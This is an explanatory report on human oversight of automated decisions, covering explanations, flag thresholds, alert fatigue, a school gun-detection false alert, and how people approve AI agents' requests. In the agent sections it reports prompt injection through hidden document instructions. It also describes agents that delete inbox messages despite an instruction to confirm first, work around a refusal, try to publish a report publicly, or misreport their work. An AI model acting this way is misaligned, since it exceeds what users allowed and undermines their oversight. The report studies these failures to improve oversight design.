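The system's answer improved accuracy and left confidence almost unchanged. The explanation raised confidence, so an office that judged explanations by asking caseworkers how confident they felt would have considered it a success, even though accuracy barely changed.

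Asking people whether an explanation was useful has the same weakness. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for simulated patients. An AI system's suggested dose influenced their prescriptions, but also showing the weight given to each input factor did not increase that influence. Doctors' reports of how useful the weights were had no relation to whether the weights had changed their prescriptions.

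### Mixed results in medicine

Medical studies show the same gap between clinicians' opinions of explanations and the effect of explanations on their decisions. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Each study had at least 30 participants, so the mixed results are not due to very small samples.

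The effect of explanations depends partly on whether the advice is correct. Two of the studies in their review found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice, and three found that explanations did more damage when the advice was wrong. In two others, clinicians trusted the system less after seeing it explain a wrong answer, which is the desired response. A study that includes only correct advice can't detect these differences. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but every recommendation its participants saw was correct, so they could improve by agreeing more.

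Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, all involving medical images. Clinicians' understanding of the system, whether self-reported or demonstrated, improved in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong outputs, and only two found that they did. The evidence is also weak overall, since 33 of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

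Heatmaps did poorly in the better studies. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, and their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain, and when surgeons changed a decision because of the heatmap, 31% of the changes were for the worse. In another, 45 emergency physicians used heatmaps with chest X-rays during their normal work and did not alter their diagnoses. In a further experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added.

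Explanations that show similar cases, or the smallest change that would alter the decision, did better, though on less evidence. Sixteen clinicians who saw similar past cases improved their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the largest randomised study, 118 people preferred images altered just enough to change the diagnosis over two kinds of heatmap, and reported better understanding and more trust. But those participants were not medical experts, and preferring an explanation doesn't show that it helps people catch errors. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that examples work because people have to compare them with the case in front of them, whereas they can glance at a heatmap and move on.

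### Explanations that exposed mistakes

In some experiments, explanations did help people reject wrong answers. The clearest examples come from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the screen also highlighted the system's path through the maze. When the system was wrong, this path ran through a wall.

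The highlighted path made no difference in small mazes, where people could easily find the way themselves, or in medium-sized ones. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. Following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze that size.

The researchers then made checking harder by replacing the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information, but people who got them accepted as many wrong answers as people with no explanation. The researchers also made checking easier by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw that version, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid them 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze.

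Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will skip it. This fits the maze results well, but the researchers designed the explanations in those tasks so that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Real systems don't guarantee that.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) reports encouraging results for ordinary readers on a more realistic task. In the study, 4,302 people recruited online in 2019 read sentences from radiology reports and decided whether each described something normal or abnormal. Some saw no AI prediction, some saw only a prediction, and some saw a prediction and a line naming the words that had most influenced it. Three people judged each sentence under each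 set of conditions, and the researchers used the majority answer.

Naming the words behind a prediction helped most with sentences that the group without AI had got wrong. It raised the share of correct answers from 76.4% to 88.9% when the model was right about such a sentence, and from 25% to 50% when the model was wrong too. The second result is more striking because it means that people rejected wrong predictions they might otherwise have accepted. They probably did so because some of the words were plainly irrelevant. When the words named for a prediction of "abnormal" were "left" or "cochlear nerve", a reader could see that they only described a place in the body.

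These findings call for caution because the researchers never recorded what participants thought before seeing the prediction, and used the answers of the group without AI instead. The sentences this group misread were also a small part of the data. Genc and colleagues conclude that explanations helped more when the model was confident, but their regressions show a clear benefit only when its confidence was low.

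Written reasons can help too. The last experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* used verbal logic questions like those on American law school entrance exams. Eighty students each answered ten questions with an AI system that was right on six.

| What students saw | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
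| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Reasons written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Reasons written by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the language model's reasons followed more correct answers and corrected more wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the system's own 60%. But each group had only 20 students, and even the best group left more than half of the system's mistakes uncorrected. In an experiment by the same researchers on the visual puzzles, people who saw written reasons corrected 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could be due to chance.

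### Does an explanation have to be checkable?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, account for much of this pattern with the hypothesis that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. An explanation of how the model works may be useful for repairing the model or predicting where it will fail, but it won't help with the case at hand unless it also makes the answer easier to check.

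Finding a route through a maze can require searching the whole maze, but checking a proposed route only requires following it. Many mathematical problems also have solutions that are hard to find but easy to confirm. When a system proposes solutions and a person checks them, the two together can do better than either alone, even if the system is less accurate than the person.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the system's answer and whether people using the system did better than either people or the system alone.

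| | Beat both person and system | Did so equally without the explanation | Did not beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed checking | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not allow checking | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The split is so clean that it may be suspect. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking, and they describe checkability as a spectrum that depends on the person and the task as well as the explanation. They put expert-written reasons for logic questions in the second row. Yet in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, students answering similar questions beat the system when a language model wrote the reasons. Those reasons may have been easier to check, but unless a measure of checkability is agreed beforehand, any success could be counted as support.

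The hypothesis also sets a high standard for success. Explanations in the used-car experiment raised average accuracy without helping people check anything, because they led people to agree more often with a model that was more accurate than they were. That gain is no reason to keep a person in the process, since the office could get a larger one by accepting every output.

The named words in the radiology reports are a harder case because Fok and Weld class weights on words as explanations that normally don't allow checking, yet these words seem to have helped readers reject wrong predictions. The readers had all the evidence in a single sentence and could tell when a word had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Fok and Weld acknowledge that an explanation sometimes reveals an obvious mismatch between the model's reasoning and what a person would expect. But spotting a bad reason doesn't establish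 the right answer. A maze may have a way out even if the system's route runs through a wall, and a claim may be irregular even if the system flagged it for an irrelevant reason.

The written directions in the maze study could be checked in principle, but they did not help because checking them took so much work. The best reading of the evidence is therefore that an explanation helps people catch mistakes when it makes checking easier than redoing the task. This is still a hypothesis for office work, because its strongest support comes from puzzles.

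For the woman's claim, "October earnings conflict, and two payslips are on file" passes this test because the caseworker can read two dates instead of reworking the whole claim. "Earnings gap: +54" fails unless it leads the caseworker to the same payslips. Some systems predict a future event, such as whether a child will enter care. No explanation can let an operator verify that prediction today, but a good one can still let the operator verify the facts behind it. In Allegheny County, checking those facts might have exposed the false zeros.

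### Hearing the other side

All five kinds of explanation usually support the system's output. A designer could instead show the evidence on each side. The model that suggested causes for the woman's earnings gap left two on its short list, and the screen could set them out like this:

| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paydays in one month | The payroll figure is exactly double the declared one, and November 1 was a Sunday | None on file | The dates on the payslips |
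| Unreported overtime | The payroll figure is higher than the declared one | Overtime rarely comes to exactly a month's pay | The overtime line on the payslips |

This gives the caseworker a reason to open the payslips and shows what to look for. A study in Ud Din and colleagues' review supports the approach. Ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, in a format the researchers called "judicial". They made more accurate diagnoses than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched the system's reliability. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but this was one of only two studies in the review that found a protective effect against wrong outputs.

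A second model could also argue against the first, but operators may treat the mere existence of an objection as evidence, just as the car buyers did with agreement. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on an AI system when a second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the system was right. They cite another in which people relied too much on unanimous panels of AI advisers and hesitated when the panels were widely split.

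Suppose the office has a second model argue against every flag, and this makes caseworkers ten percentage points less likely to uphold any flag, right or wrong. Each month they would stop 98 fewer sound claims and pay 16 more irregular ones. The office might prefer that result, but caseworkers would be no better at telling right flags from wrong ones, and raising the threshold for a flag could have the same kind of effect.

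For that, the second model has to give them something they can check, such as "The employer may have paid November's wages early, so check the second payslip." "This claimant may have an innocent explanation" is not enough, because it applies to every claim. Letting people ask questions may also help. Fok and Weld's list includes two studies in which people answered questions about long texts. Those who got a fixed written argument did not beat the system, while those who could question it in conversation did. The studies differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that conversation was the reason.

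The independence of the two models matters less when their arguments refer to records. A second model built on the same language model may miss the same things as the first, and if neither accounts for early paydays, their arguments will be about the wrong issues. But a caseworker who opens the payslip will still see the date.

### Choosing an explanation

For an office like this one, the evidence supports some fairly specific rules.

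- Start with a fact that the caseworker can check, and link it to the record that would confirm or contradict it. If no such record exists, don't present the explanation as support for the output.
- Compare the time needed to check the explanation with the time needed to decide the case afresh. If they are about the same, simplify the explanation or leave it out.
- Give weights on input factors mainly to the analyst, who can look for odd patterns across many claims. Show a caseworker the one or two facts that mattered most, with their sources, so that an irrelevant or false one stands out.
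- Use heatmaps to direct attention to part of an image, and never as proof that the system has read it correctly.
- Choose similar past cases by a fixed rule, and include cases that turned out either way. Three confirmed frauds would make almost any claim look suspicious.
- Use the smallest change to identify which figure to check. It describes where the model draws its line, so a caseworker shouldn't treat it as advice about what the claimant ought to have earned.
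- Require a language model to tie each reason to a record, and remove any sentence that speculates about the claimant's honesty.
- Show that two sources agree only if they rest on different evidence. If both used the payroll feed, the screen should count them as one source.
- Try any explanation on correct and wrong outputs, and report the two results separately. An explanation that increases agreement with both may suit a system that is nearly always right, but an office whose flags are wrong 86% of the time should reject it.

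## Setting alerts and approval requests

A link to the payslips can help a caseworker review a flag faster, but the benefits office still has to decide how many flags to raise. At its original threshold, the system raises 1,140 a month. If each one takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all takes 380 hours.

Suppose the office raises the score threshold from 50 to somewhere in the sixties, which lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 97%.

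| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular claims flagged | 160 | 120 |
| Sound claims flagged | 980 | 294 |
| Total flags | 1,140 | 414 |
| Precision | 14% | 29% |
| Irregular claims missed | 40 | 80 |
| Review time | 380 hours | 138 hours |

The stricter threshold doubles the precision and cuts the work by almost two-thirds, but it also doubles the number of misses. To choose between the two, the office should look at the 726 flags that only the original threshold produces, of which 40 are right. Reviewing them takes 242 hours, or about six hours for each irregular claim found, compared with little more than an hour for each of the 120 that the stricter threshold also catches.

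### What a miss costs

The six hours may still be worthwhile. On the earlier figures, a review costs £12, paying an irregular claim loses £420, and caseworkers miss one irregular claim in five. The 726 extra reviews cost £8,712 and save 40 × 0.8 × £420 = £13,440, so the original threshold saves a net £4,728 a month.

That sum leaves out the claimants. The extra flags include 686 on sound claims, and if a flag stops the payment, each of those people waits for money the office owes them. Once the office values a delay at £7 or more, the harm outweighs the saving and the stricter threshold wins. In general, a claim is worth flagging if

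p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the chance that the claim is irregular, r is the share of irregular claims that caseworkers catch on review, L is the loss from paying one, c is the cost of a review, and d is the harm done by delaying a sound claim. With d at zero, this gives the earlier cut-off of 3.6%. With d at £20, p has to be above 9%. About 5% of claims scoring in the fifties are irregular and 10% of those in the sixties, so a £20 delay would put the threshold at about 60.

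Managers have to choose the value of d, because no data can supply it, and they should write it down. Otherwise, whoever sets the threshold chooses it implicitly. The value can differ greatly between systems with similar accuracy. DWP's tool for urgent messages has about the same precision as the invented office's system, but a case manager can read a message quickly, and missing one could lead to a death.

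### When there are more flags than hours

The formula assumes somebody reviews every flag. If the six caseworkers can each spare 40 hours a month, together they have 240 hours, which is enough for 720 reviews.

| How the office uses up to 240 hours | Claims reviewed | Irregular claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, in order of arrival | 720 | 101 |
| Stricter threshold, every flag | 414 | 120 |
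| Original threshold, highest scores first | 720 | 139 |

Reviewing the original flags in order of arrival reaches fewer irregular claims than using the stricter threshold, and takes 102 hours longer. Reviewing the highest scores first is better than either, but it leaves 420 flags unopened, and the office has to decide what happens to those claims. If flags stop payments and the office decides nothing, 420 people will wait for a review that never happens. Releasing the payments would let through about 21 irregular claims.

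The caseworkers could also spread their time over all 1,140 flags, spending less than 13 minutes on each. They would probably drop the slowest checks first, such as phoning an employer, and those are often the checks that expose a mistake.

### Alert fatigue

People who get many false or trivial alerts start to dismiss them without reading them, which hospital staff call alert fatigue. In a 2006 review of drug safety alerts, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, because clinicians may have been right to override many of the alerts, just as staff in the benefits office would be right to override 86% of their flags. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found stronger evidence of fatigue in 2017, when they showed that primary care clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as they received more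 of them, particularly repeated ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether people notice a dangerous request among routine ones. The trial used an AI agent, which is software that carries out a task in many steps and often asks its user to approve a step before taking it. Anthropic, an AI company, paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of a routine one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

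The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, which probably made them careless. Those who answered 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, even at the best rate in the trial, five in six dangerous commands got through.

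### Limits from industrial control rooms

Engineers at industrial plants have dealt with excessive alarms for decades. In the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Engineers now design alarms for such plants using ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of engineering users. Under both, an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is acceptable. ISA-18.2 puts the most an operator can manage over time at about two every ten minutes, and describes more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. It also suggests giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

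These limits are based more on engineering experience than on controlled experiments, and the numbers don't apply to office work. A control-room operator may deal with an alarm in a minute or two, while a caseworker in the invented office spends about 20 minutes on each flag. The caseworker gets only about nine flags a working day, far fewer than one every ten minutes, but they take three hours to handle.

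The methods behind the limits transfer better. Engineers count alarms per person and look at the worst ten minutes as well as the average. The benefits office could count alerts per person each day and look at the worst day as well as the average. A monthly average would hide a flood of flags that arrives in one morning, like the one from the broken payroll feed. The office would do better to raise a single alert about the feed and hold back the individual flags.

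ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as something that requires a timely response from the operator. A message that requires no action belongs in a log or a daily summary. Baltimore County's schools did not follow that rule with their gun detection alerts.

### The Kenwood alert

| Time on October 20, 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert goes out to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department |
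| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the images and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The times come from Baltimore County Public Schools, and the number of recipients comes from the state's inspector general for education, whose findings The Baltimore Banner reported. The reviewers did their job in two minutes. Everything that went wrong afterwards happened because the people who acted either did not receive the cancellation or did not register it.

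Alert fatigue is a poor explanation for why the principal missed the cancellation, because the principal didn't ignore the alert. The district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, but the district has 165 schools, so a single principal may have seen few. The principal told investigators they noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and talking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds. Enlarging the image on a phone could hide the cancellation, so someone worried enough to look closely was more likely to miss it.

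Training might have helped. The district told investigators that principals had attended in-person sessions before the system went live, but the inspector general could not verify this because the district had no attendance logs.

The alert also changed as people passed it on, starting as a text message with a link and becoming a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The cancellation stayed within the notification system. Ten people in the police department had been on the list for the original alert, but the precinct was acting on a call from a colleague.

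The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and have staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of by text message, so that everyone sees the same format. The Baltimore Banner reports that the district agreed to adopt the recommendations. A common format helps only if the app keeps the cancellation visible when someone zooms in.

### The lawsuit

The four teenagers filed their lawsuit on November 17, 2026. It alleges that school officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the teenagers, writes in *Omnilert Litigation* that the complaint also alleges that Omnilert's own reviewers missed the error, and that the principal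 sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether the alert was still active. The teenagers want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review.

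The complaint also alleges that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the inspector general found only that fewer than 1% of alerts required a call to the police. Some of the others showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so they weren't necessarily all false positives.

Cancellation was by far the most common outcome of an alert in this district. The designers could have planned for that by making the cancellation the most prominent thing on the screen.

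### Withdrawing an alert

A cancellation has to reach everyone who has a copy of the alert, including people who got it second-hand. A separate message can't do that reliably, so it is safer to change the alert itself so that anyone who opens the old link sees "Cancelled at 7:06" across the image. A screenshot taken before the cancellation will still look live, so whoever receives one needs a way to check whether the alert is still active.

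The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends building that check into the police response. The alert system would log cancellations automatically in the dispatch system, and dispatchers would have to verify an alert's status before sending officers. Officers would be told that the call had started with an AI alert, and nobody could override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agreed. The group represents a party in the case, but its proposals make sense whoever was at fault. At Kenwood, the dispatcher's check would have worked even though the principal had missed the cancellation.

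The district could also have interrupted fewer people. Principals received alerts for awareness, at the same time as the reviewers who had to decide whether the alerts were valid. If the system had held the principal's copy until the review ended, the principal would have learned of the alert and its cancellation together, two minutes later. In a real shooting, that delay could matter because a principal can lock the doors. As a compromise, the system could send the alert to the reviewers first, then to the principal if the reviewers validate it or don't respond within, say, 30 seconds. The reviewers took longer than that on the evening of October 20, so the principal's copy would also have had to show "under review" and then be updated when the alert was cancelled.

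The benefits office has the same problem, but it develops more slowly. When an analyst discovers the broken payroll feed and withdraws 900 flags, some will already have stopped payments or prompted letters to claimants, and a caseworker may have mentioned one in an email to the fraud team. Deleting the flags from the dashboard doesn't undo any of this. The office needs a record of everything that happened because of each flag, so that when it withdraws a flag, it can also release the payment and correct the letter.

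### How people answer AI agents

An agent requesting approval stops and waits for permission before doing something that is usually fine, whereas an alert reports that something may be wrong. Most of the figures on how people respond to approval requests come from programmers.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Users often reject a plan because they want something done differently, but the higher rejection rate suggests that they engage more with questions about their goals than with questions about single commands.

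Many people stop answering approval requests altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That is partly convincing, but users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections, and some did so because the agent was slow. The interruptions therefore show that users were present, but are weak evidence that they would catch a harmful action.

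*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave too little information. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may repeatedly approve requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than because their trust has grown.

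In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people without a software background, who are closer to office operators. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, and an automated reviewer decided for another. A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

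Users who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of overreach, 20 percentage points less than users who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The three arrangements differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why these users approved more.

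By Yan's figures, people asked to approve each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's trial. Yan's participants answered only 18 requests, more than a third of which should have been refused, and they had just practised judging examples of each kind. In ordinary use, bad requests are much rarer and come after hundreds of good ones.

### What a request should show

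A request can look harmless when the harm comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document the agent reads cause it to copy raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

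The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 such requests each. The user's original instructions forbade half of the requests. Each volunteer saw one of four designs.

| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
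| Also the original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last design added no facts to the log. Its adjusted advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the data are also compatible with no difference. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with either design.

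Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions in a test where half the requests were for forbidden actions. The design also took twice as long to read as the short description. Someone who answers 100 requests a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27, so an office can use this design only if it sends fewer requests.

Suppose the benefits office gives its caseworkers an agent that can read claim files and write emails. A caseworker asks it to find out when the woman with two October paydays received her wages. The agent prepares a letter to her employer and asks for approval.

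| What the caseworker needs | Poor request | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | "Send email?" | Send the file "pay query" to the payroll office at her employer |
| The original instruction | Not shown | "Ask for the October pay dates. Share nothing else about her claim" |
| The combined effect | Not shown | The agent made the file from her full claim record. The employer would receive her rent and childcare costs |
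| Whether the office can undo it | Not shown | No. The office cannot recall an email sent outside |
| Evidence | Not shown | Links to the two steps in which the agent copied the record |

The first three rows and the last follow the design that Hossain and colleagues tested. The fourth row follows *Let the Agent Do It?*, which suggests that requests show whether and how the user can reverse an action. The better request describes the effect and leaves the caseworker to compare it with the instruction, which takes a few seconds.

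The description of the effect must not come from the agent, because an agent that has followed hidden instructions may give a false account of its work. Hossain and colleagues used separate software that records each step and tracks which files were used to produce others. The software detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a test without human reviewers. A caseworker who is used to seeing warnings may take their absence as a sign of safety, so a request should also show when part of the record is missing.

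More evidence doesn't always make people better at finding errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants checked agents' work by running tests and inspecting the results, but they often never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether they caught defects or missed them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied ways of displaying an agent's steps. One design helped people find errors faster, but Hossain and colleagues note that it also raised their false confidence. It is therefore worth telling the caseworker which check would settle the matter, in this case opening the attachment.

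### Which actions should need approval

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Software blocks the most dangerous actions outright and allows low-risk ones without asking, and a person decides on the rest. In the benefits office, the lists might look like this:

- Allow: reading the claim the caseworker has open, drafting a letter, adding a note to the file.
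- Ask: sending anything outside the office, stopping or releasing a payment, opening another claimant's file.
- Never: deleting records, changing a claimant's bank details, recording a finding of fraud.

An agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would send very few requests. Anthropic used its own model to estimate that 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by agents using its models. Nearly half of those sampled actions were in software engineering, where work is unusually easy to undo. The share would be higher for an agent that writes to claimants and employers. Reversibility alone is also too narrow a test. The office can release a stopped payment, but the woman would get her £420 five working days after asking, and her rent may be due before then.

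For the actions in the middle, an automated check can reduce the number of requests. In the trial with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the plainly dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it allowed. Having them review those commands would have added almost no protection, although people who saw fewer requests might have read them more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. Allowing 11% of dangerous commands is too many for an action such as changing bank details, so a fixed rule that always blocks that action is safer.

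The office should write the "never" list itself. When Yan's participants had the choice, they mostly chose "ask", which let them decide case by case but meant deciding under pressure. Software outside the agent also has to enforce the list. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway.

A refusal can fail in a similar way if it covers only one command. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website, but the automated check blocked it. If a caseworker refuses to let an agent email the woman's claim record to her employer, the refusal should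 also stop the agent from uploading the record to the employer's website.

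## Giving operators the means and authority to intervene

A caseworker who refuses an agent's request stops one action. A wrong flag may call for more, because the same fault could be affecting a thousand other claims or could have stopped payments last month. The caseworker needs a way to act on those claims or to reach somebody who can. In the invented benefits office, interventions could range from correcting one flag to reopening old decisions.

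| Intervention | Who may use it | What the system does meanwhile | What the office records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one output | The caseworker on the claim | Keeps running, with the caseworker's decision in place of the flag | The flag, the new decision and the fact behind it |
| Hold a case | The caseworker, for up to three working days | Takes no further action on that claim | The missing evidence and the deadline |
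| Refer it upward | The caseworker, to a named supervisor | Keeps the claim on hold | The question, the answer and who gave it |
| Stop the system for a class of claims | Any caseworker until the end of the day, then the analyst | Scores all other claims | The class, the suspected fault and the claims affected |
| Stop the system entirely | The manager on duty | Flags nothing | The reason, and the test it must pass before restarting |
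| Reopen past decisions | The analyst proposes it and a manager approves | Runs only if someone has fixed the fault | Each claim checked, the result and any money repaid |

### How each intervention fails

A correction does little good if the next caseworker can't see it. The woman whose November wages arrived on October 30 will have no wages in November's payroll feed, because her next payday is December 1. She will correctly declare £1,100 for November, and the system will find a conflict again. A second caseworker will have to work out the cause again unless the screen shows what the first one learned about her pay dates.

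A hold can become a refusal that nobody decided on. If the woman's £420 payment stops while a caseworker waits for a payslip, the hold affects her as an upheld flag would. The office therefore needs a deadline for resolving holds and a rule for what happens if it passes. Paying at the deadline carries an expected loss of about £59 for an average flag, which is 14% of £420, and about £147 for a claim scoring in the eighties. The office might pay the average claim at the deadline and have a supervisor decide on the high-scoring one.

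Referrals can take more time than the supervisor has. If caseworkers refer 5% of the month's 1,140 flags and each referral takes half an hour, the supervisor needs about 29 hours. If unsure caseworkers refer 20%, the supervisor needs 114 hours, and the referred claims wait in a new queue.

To stop the system for one class of claims, operators need a more precise control than an on-off switch. A caseworker who sees zero income recorded on three claims with ordinary payslips should be able to pause flags on all claims that rely on the same payroll feed. If only the provider can do this, caseworkers may have to clear the same false flag hundreds of times, much as call screeners in Allegheny County worked around a fault that remained in the tool.

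People should not rely on the system to stop itself. The EDPS points out that a system may detect high uncertainty and still continue, unless its designers gave it an explicit way to hand control to a person.

To reopen past decisions, the office needs records that it kept before it knew of a problem. Suppose the analyst realises in March that caseworkers have been upholding flags caused by early paydays. The analyst can search for claims with upheld flags in which the payroll figure was exactly double the declared one, then check the pay dates. This works only if the office stored the figures used on the day of each decision, along with the system's version and the caseworker's reason. Otherwise, the office has to wait for claimants to complain.

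### What takes over after a stop

When the system stops, the office still has 10,000 claims a month and 240 hours of caseworkers' time. Reviewing every claim would take more than 3,300 hours. Caseworkers have time to review 720, and if they chose those at random, about 14 would be irregular, compared with 139 when they review the highest-scoring claims. Caseworkers miss one irregular claim in five, so at £420 a claim the difference is about £42,000 a month, or £2,000 per working day.

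Based on that figure, turning the system off for two days to investigate a suspected fault would cost the office about £4,000, which is hardly enough to justify waiting for a director's signature before stopping it. Using a simple rule while the system is off would reduce the loss further. For example, caseworkers could review claims whose declared earnings differ from the payroll feed by more than a fifth, provided that the fault isn't in the payroll feed.

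The office should write this procedure in advance and try it on an ordinary day. The EDPS quotes the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who argues that jumping into an emergency at the last minute is something "humans do not do well". Benefits staff have more time to respond than pilots, but those who have relied on scores for three years may have forgotten how they chose claims without them.

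### The effort of disagreeing

Software can make one answer much easier than the other. Suppose a caseworker can uphold a flag with one click but must write a justification to clear it, which takes three minutes. Clearing all 980 wrong flags would then take 49 hours of writing a month, about a fifth of the caseworkers' available time. A tired caseworker could avoid the writing by upholding flags.

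Organisations sometimes deliberately make one decision take more effort than the other. In Allegheny County, a call screener needs a supervisor's approval to close a report with a very high score. This is sensible if wrongly closing a report does more harm than an unnecessary investigation, but it also means a screener needs permission to correct a score that is too high. In the benefits office, upholding a flag stops somebody's money, so any extra effort should be required for upholding a flag rather than dismissing it. When neither mistake is clearly worse, a reasonable default is to make accepting and overriding the system's output equally easy.

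Reasons are useful if the office asks for them whichever way the caseworker decides. "Payslip dated October 30 is for November" takes a few seconds to type, a supervisor can check it, and an analyst can count how often it occurs. "Professional judgement" helps neither of them. Choosing a reason from a menu is even quicker, but staff in a hurry may pick whatever is at the top, so the form should also have a field for the record that settled the matter.

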